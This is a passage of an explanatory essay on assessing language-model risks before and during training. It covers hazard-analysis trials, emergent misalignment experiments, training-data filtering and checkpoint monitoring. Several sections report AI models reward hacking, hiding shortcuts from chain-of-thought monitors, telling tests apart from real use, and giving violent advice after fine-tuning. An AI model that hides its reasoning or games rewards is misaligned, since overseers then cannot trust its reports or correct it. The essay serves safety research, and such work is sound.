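After the vivid stories, people named an average of 1.38 categories of harm that they had not mentioned in the first task, compared with 0.31 after the plain ones. The type of story accounted for about half of the variation left after adjusting for other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.49). People given the vivid stories also spent twice as long on the task, 16.6 minutes against 8.3. The vivid stories seem to have worked mainly by keeping people interested, because both groups listed harms at about the same rate, one every seven minutes.

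The plain stories did not increase the number of harms people listed, and some participants skimmed them or tried to copy them into their answers. A generic list of risks produced by a language model may likewise do little to help a company's engineers. Unlike a list, a story can also make an improbable harm seem urgent. The vivid stories were slightly less relevant to the projects than the plain ones, and one participant called his story "very implausible" before finding a real problem in it.

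Newer tools rely more on records of real events. *RiskRAG* (2025) presents a system that writes risk reports using other model cards and past incidents. In a preliminary study, 50 developers rated its reports above the risk sections of the original cards on every measure. This suggests that developers like the reports, but they may not learn anything from them that would change their plans. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool that ranks past incidents by their relevance to a planned product, based on the product's technology, operation and users. Such a tool could have shown a team planning Grok's image editing earlier cases of sexualised deepfakes, but it would be less useful for kinds of harm that have never been reported.

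These trials tested prompts, checklists and stories, which correspond to the third step of the design-stage assessment and part of the fourth. None tested a full STPA or FMEA. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon, 2023) applied both methods to text-to-image AI, covering data processing, the connection to other models, and use, and found a broad range of failures and hazards. As a case study, it could not show whether a team with a good checklist and the same amount of time would have found them too.

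### Why counting hazards is a poor test

Suppose two teams review the imaginary assistant's approval reward. One lists ten ways a reply might contain a factual mistake. The other lists a single hazard, that the reward will teach the model to agree with people in crisis. The first team would score higher in a trial that counts harms, even though the second would be more likely to prevent a death. Counting categories, as Nahar and colleagues do, partly solves this problem because the ten mistakes would fall into one or two categories, but it still treats every category as equally important.

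The aviation trial of STPA used a better measure, because its organisers could compare the experts' findings with actual failures. Researchers could do the same with AI products. Wu and colleagues already had suitable material, since they adapted their scenarios from real incidents and chose participants who had not heard of those incidents. They measured the number, likelihood and severity of the harms that reviewers found. They could also have counted how many reviewers found the harm that occurred in the real incident.

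That measure has its own bias, because it doesn't count serious hazards that a team found but that have not yet hurt anyone. It also doesn't measure false alarms. A team that lists 200 hazards will probably include the one that occurred, but its engineers may never get to it. A fair trial would therefore limit each team to a short ranked list, which a manager could also act on more easily.

Finding a hazard helps only if someone acts on it. Nahar and colleagues sent a follow-up survey to 25 of their participants two months later and got nine replies. The six people who had read vivid stories described the kind of design-stage changes that hazard analysis should produce, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, checking the safety of data before fine-tuning, and tightening labelling standards. None of the three who had read plain stories described a specific change to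 a product.

This is encouraging but very weak evidence. Nobody checked the replies, and people who had changed something had more reason to answer. The researchers say nine replies are too few for statistical conclusions.

### Language models as hazard analysts

A full STPA involves a lot of writing. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions. If each action can be unsafe in four ways, the team has 80 unsafe control actions to consider, and four possible causes for each give 320 loss scenarios.

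Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, tested whether ChatGPT and Gemini could do safety assessments alone. The study used STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause problems. Both models performed poorly, though ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and followed the requested format more closely. They failed to apply systems thinking, which means considering how the parts of a system affect each other, and did not follow up on their own earlier answers.

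Those are serious faults in an STPA, because the method is meant to find dangerous interactions and each stage builds on the one before. A list of unsafe control actions that does not connect to the original losses is only brainstorming, even if it uses STPA headings. But models have improved a great deal since this test, especially at long tasks with many dependent steps, so the failure to follow up on earlier answers is a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

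Tests published in 2026 also predate the current models. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) appeared in the journal Safety Science in February. It calls for better prompts, training on specialised material and stronger reasoning to make automated studies more reliable.

Models look more useful when an analyst works with them. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton questioned ChatGPT and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) step by step about examples from healthcare and aviation. Their exploratory findings were more favourable than those of Kaya and colleagues. Sujan worked on both studies, so the difference probably reflects the analyst's involvement more than the researchers' standards.

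In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that developers rarely use hazard analysis because it takes too much time and expertise, and that language models could reduce the need for both. To illustrate this, they used GPT-4o to help analyse a simple application that recommends walking trails. The model suggested 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

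The researchers had not expected some of these hazards, such as the application recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. Others were hardly hazards, such as the system not supporting customisation, which was matched to the loss "lack of personalization". This entry shows why the *STPA Handbook* tells analysts to start from losses that people would find unacceptable. If any missing feature counts as a loss, a model can produce hazards indefinitely.

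Reviewing the results takes much longer than generating them. At two minutes per hazard, a person would need almost 39 hours to check all 1,159. Hong and colleagues had the model merge them into 50 under human supervision. That list was manageable, but still about five times as long as the handbook recommends at this level, and they designed safeguards for only three of the hazards. Merging can also hide a rare and serious hazard in a broad entry about "inaccurate information". The example had no comparison group, so it does not show how many of the 50 a developer would have found in an afternoon without the model.

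Testing a model against past incidents is also harder than testing people, because the model's training data may include accounts of them. A model that "predicts" sycophancy from a description of OpenAI's 2025 update may be repeating the post-mortem. Researchers would need to use incidents that happened after the model's training data ends, or that companies have kept private. A company could test a model on its own private incidents by giving the model the design documents for an old feature and comparing the hazards it lists with the internal log of what went wrong.

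### Measuring whether designs change

A company with many product teams could learn more by randomly choosing some teams to do a hazard analysis before building a major feature, letting the others follow their usual process, and recording which designs changed for safety reasons. Suppose 20% of teams normally make such a change and the analysis raises this to 50%. With about 40 teams in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

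Measuring harm directly would take far more teams. If one launch in ten led to a serious incident and hazard analysis halved that rate, the company would need about 435 launches in each group for the same chance of detecting the effect. Few companies launch that many major features, so design changes are probably the most practical outcome to measure. People outside the teams would have to judge whether each change mattered, without knowing which group had made it, because a team that has spent weeks on an analysis will want to show that it was useful.

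## What model experiments show about foreseeing and preventing risks early

One objection to assessing a language model's risks before training is that nobody knows what the model will do until it is trained. If so, even an assessment by a team skilled at hazard analysis may be little more than guesswork.

Experiments on models support part of this objection. Developers can predict a model's average performance quite well but its specific abilities much less well, and one dangerous effect of training surprised even researchers in the field. But developers do not always need a forecast, because some early choices reduce a risk whatever its size. The clearest example is leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

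### What developers can forecast

Forecasts usually start from training loss. During pre-training, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) over and over, and the loss measures how badly it does. As developers use more computing power, or "compute", the loss falls along a regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. A simple version is:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The developer estimates E, a and b by training small models.

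Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and the part of the loss above E is 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces this part by a fifth. The developer can therefore expect it to be about 0.51 at 1,000 units and 0.41 at 10,000, before paying for either run. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that loss changed predictably across models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), even after they removed some of the training data.

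A model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, but a developer worried about weapons needs to know about a tiny part of it. Abilities that depend on many steps are also hard to predict from a smooth loss curve. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. A developer that tests only whole attacks will see almost no successes and then a sudden jump, whereas one that tests the separate steps will get more warning.

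Pre-training also explains less of a model's ability than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements increasingly come from later techniques, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more compute on each answer. A forecast based on pre-training compute leaves out these improvements.

Recent forecasts have a mixed record. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This was an honest forecast, but its range is so wide that it is unlikely to be wrong, and developers can learn little from it about their next models.

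They also reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Extending that trend would have predicted tasks of an hour or two by the end of 2026. By December the best models were often finishing tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The forecast looks much too low, though the comparison is rough because "reliably" and "often" are different standards.

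A narrower forecast from 2025 holds up better. Google DeepMind warned in its model card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro that revisions of the model over the next few months might reach the company's critical level for helping novices do serious harm. That same year, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes all three statements.

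Google DeepMind predicted one version of a model from the previous version, and Meta uses its reference classes the same way. The statements from Anthropic and OpenAI weaken the case for waiting until a model is finished, because both companies had finished models to test and still could not be sure. They do not prove the forecast right, since they concern other companies' models and both companies were acting as a precaution.

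### A hazard found by experiment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code, which was the obvious risk. When asked questions unrelated to programming, it also told people to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

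They also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational material, but neither had the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the context in which the model learned to write them mattered.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had picked because they brought out interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is fairer, though it still comes from questions that invite misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

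*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) then showed that the effect was not limited to code. The researchers wrote sets of good and bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any of the bad sets made models broadly misaligned, while training on the good sets did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers instead of showing it examples.

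Models trained on subtly wrong advice became slightly more misaligned than models trained on absurdly wrong advice. A reviewer who skimmed the data for obvious errors might therefore reject the slightly less harmful dataset and approve the other.

Screening training data for harmful content could fail too. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes fine-tuning on harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned, as were 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on a taste for toilet humour. Another team had measured 4.0% after training on insecure code. Either harmless data can be about as risky as harmful data, or the usual test also picks up less sinister problems, such as a general loss of quality.

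A team using STPA in 2024 would probably have asked what happens if training rewards wrong answers. It would have listed bad code and bad brake advice. It is hard to imagine anyone adding bank robbery to that list, so the objection is right on this point.

Later work suggests that the hazard is less consistent across models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where misaligned behaviour on a test of deception rose by 23 percentage points. But only two of 12 openly available models became misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. One of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. A version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while one trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

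Whether a model becomes misaligned depends on its training data as well as its size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another team's results for Qwen3-32B, which showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but a misalignment rate of about 42% after training on medical data. If a developer first tests a new reward on a small, cheap model, a reassuring result may therefore not carry over to the large model or to different data.

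A single misalignment rate can also obscure how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 13 training datasets, with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A risk register would need to list these behaviours separately, because they need different safeguards. A filter for abusive language, for example, does not prevent sycophancy.

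Researchers are also learning to anticipate emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the origin of the effect in four open models and found internal features linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model misbehave in up to 62% of cases. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

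If that account is right, part of the hazard is already in place when pre-training ends. Nobody has shown that removing the stories would remove the hazard, and a training corpus without villains would be unusual. But a team planning a new model today can list emergent misalignment in its risk register, which it could not have done in 2024.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Filtering the training data is the best-studied example of an early choice that changes risk. A developer scans the text it has collected, removes documents about a dangerous subject and trains a model on the rest. The developer can do this without knowing how dangerous the model would otherwise have been.

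Researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, the same month. The table compares these two studies with Rathi and Radford's later one. In all three, the researchers trained models from scratch with and without the filter.

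| | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium" | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters |
| Material removed | Biology that could help with weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medicine, as a harmless substitute |
| Effect on that knowledge | Down to the level of guessing on the harder test | From 33.7% to 30.8% correct (guessing scores 25%) | Around the level of guessing on medical exams |
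| Cost to other abilities | None observed | No significant loss | None noticeable on exam questions |
| Resistance to retraining | Up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens | Not tested | Ten times that of a leading method for unlearning |

O'Brien and colleagues filtered training documents in two stages. A keyword list cleared more than 90% of them, and a small language model classified the rest. The second stage used less than 1% of the compute needed for training. A stricter version removed everything the keyword list caught, 8% to 9% of documents.

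The researchers then attacked their own models by retraining them on biology papers, as someone who had downloaded the weights might do. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining, but the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

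The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips. The researchers expect good data to be the bigger obstacle for an attacker. Even the fairly harmless collection of biology papers and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering does not prevent a model from using dangerous facts supplied to it later, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents containing those facts.

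Filtering training data also seems to limit what a model knows but not how it tends to behave. Models trained on less toxic text have sometimes been easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any part of the data. For the imaginary chat assistant, a filter could reduce the risk that it helps with weapons but would do little about flattery, which comes from the approval reward.

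Anthropic's results are weaker than its summary suggests. The 33% reduction it describes is correct if one counts only the part of the score above guessing, where the filter removed 2.9 of 8.7 percentage points. But even the unfiltered model did poorly, scoring 33.7%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in the same public test. The fall to 30.8% is therefore little evidence of how much help a more capable model could give.

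Anthropic's experiment is more useful as a warning about untested safeguards. The classifier that best identified harmful documents in a trial relied only on written instructions, not labelled examples. When the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one with no filter. The trial had used documents written by a language model, and real web pages were probably too different from them. The researchers discovered this only by training models, so even a safeguard applied early needs some testing on trained models.

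Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which keeps the useful parts of a page that mentions something dangerous. Their largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Both methods worked better as models grew, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger than the ones tested. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones, contrary to the worry that a model must understand a danger to avoid it.

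Companies filter some training data, but outsiders cannot tell how well. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI says it removed harmful content, especially on biosecurity, from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies could certainly do this, "and who knows if they do it". *Deep Ignorance* notes that no developer had given precise details of what it removed or whether the filter worked.

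### Google's accidental penalty

Developers also choose early on which parts of a model's output to reward or punish. When models reason in writing before they answer, the reasoning sometimes includes explicit plans for what developers call reward hacking, which means cheating, for example by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Reading the reasoning is one of the best ways to catch this, so punishing a model for what it writes there is tempting but risky.

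In a small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

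These figures measure different things. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. In that case, the 61% drop mostly reflects a change in the model's wording, and anyone judging the run by that wording would have thought it was going very well.

In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from the penalty's input, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model less open. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more cheating, because models often learn shortcuts during this kind of training anyway. The result also comes from a single small run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents it as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

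*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce an Anthropic reward-hacking experiment with open models. The models consistently learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned in other ways. When the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original version, the model cheated while writing as if it were honestly solving the problem, even though the penalty was not designed with the model's reasoning in mind.

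Google already knew about the hazard in its own run, so a longer list of risks would not have prevented the accident. A hazard analysis could have helped by prompting the team to ask what would happen if each reward reached a part of the output that it should not, and an engineer to then check the code. Anthropic needed the same sort of check on its supposedly sealed test environment.

### The Collingridge dilemma

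David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time they do, the technology is established, and changing it is slow and expensive.

In language models, the dilemma's two difficulties, foreseeing a risk early and fixing it later, do not always occur together. Dangerous knowledge is easy to foresee but hard to remove later. Emergent misalignment was hard to foresee but proved easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues eliminated it in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples. A developer that must prioritise before training should therefore focus on hazards that, like dangerous knowledge, are easy to foresee and hard to remove.

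Filtering training data can take far less compute than retraining a model. If filtering takes 0.83% of the compute for a training run, as in *Deep Ignorance*, it saves compute on average when the chance that the developer would otherwise have to retrain the model is more than about 1 in 120. This calculation leaves out any useful biology knowledge lost along with the dangerous kind. Even so, a team can tell without a precise forecast that the chance is higher than that for a model whose weights it intends to publish.

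Collingridge's remedy was to proceed in small steps, keep decisions reversible and learn quickly while mistakes are easy to correct. The equivalent for an LLM is to assess it at planning, at intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and before release. There is still a case for doing most of the work before the final training run, but some hazards cannot be found that early.

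Saving checkpoints during training can help developers avoid emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every five steps in fine-tuning runs of about 40 steps. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Stopping before it was detectable would have preserved at least 90% of the skill in five of those runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. A developer that tested only the final model would have found a misaligned model and perhaps abandoned the project.

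The result depends on testing for the right behaviors at each checkpoint. A developer that tested only coding would have seen steady progress throughout. Fine-tuning for 40 steps also involves far less training than pre-training. The same method was less successful with medical data, where stopping early prevented untruthfulness from spreading in 67% of cases.

Running hundreds of test questions at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for signals inside the model that take less compute to check. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven internal directions related to alignment in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Across 468 checkpoints, their monitors missed 1.8% of the misaligned ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others.

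Those error rates are low, but most alarms could still be false if misalignment is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 checkpoints are misaligned. The monitor would catch nearly all 10 and also flag about 20 sound ones. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a fuller test, since the developer would thoroughly test about 30 checkpoints instead of 1,000. The researchers warn that the monitor may need recalibrating for each new training set-up to be reliable. Wang and colleagues had found that a similar internal signal sometimes warned of misalignment before ordinary tests showed any.

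Google's accident shows how a checkpoint can mislead. If the team had assessed the model by reading its reasoning, each checkpoint would have looked better than the last. At least one check has to use evidence that training does not reward or punish, such as an inspection of the code the model wrote.

Pre-release assessment is becoming less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pre-training and some architectural changes help models reason without writing anything down, and that later training can give them more control over their written reasoning. OpenAI measured these two abilities as proxies for how easily people can monitor a model. It calls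 the proxies imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

This weakens the assumption, shared by Collingridge and the original objection, that people know more the longer they wait. The finished model may be the hardest version to understand. Developers who want to keep a model's reasoning readable therefore have to start with the architecture.

Checkpoints also do not solve the other half of the dilemma, because the longer training runs, the more a company loses by stopping. Anthropic lost only three days of training when it caught Mythos Preview gaming its rewards. A company that found a similar fault two months into a run would lose far more by starting again, so the first checkpoints should come within days, each with its own stop condition.
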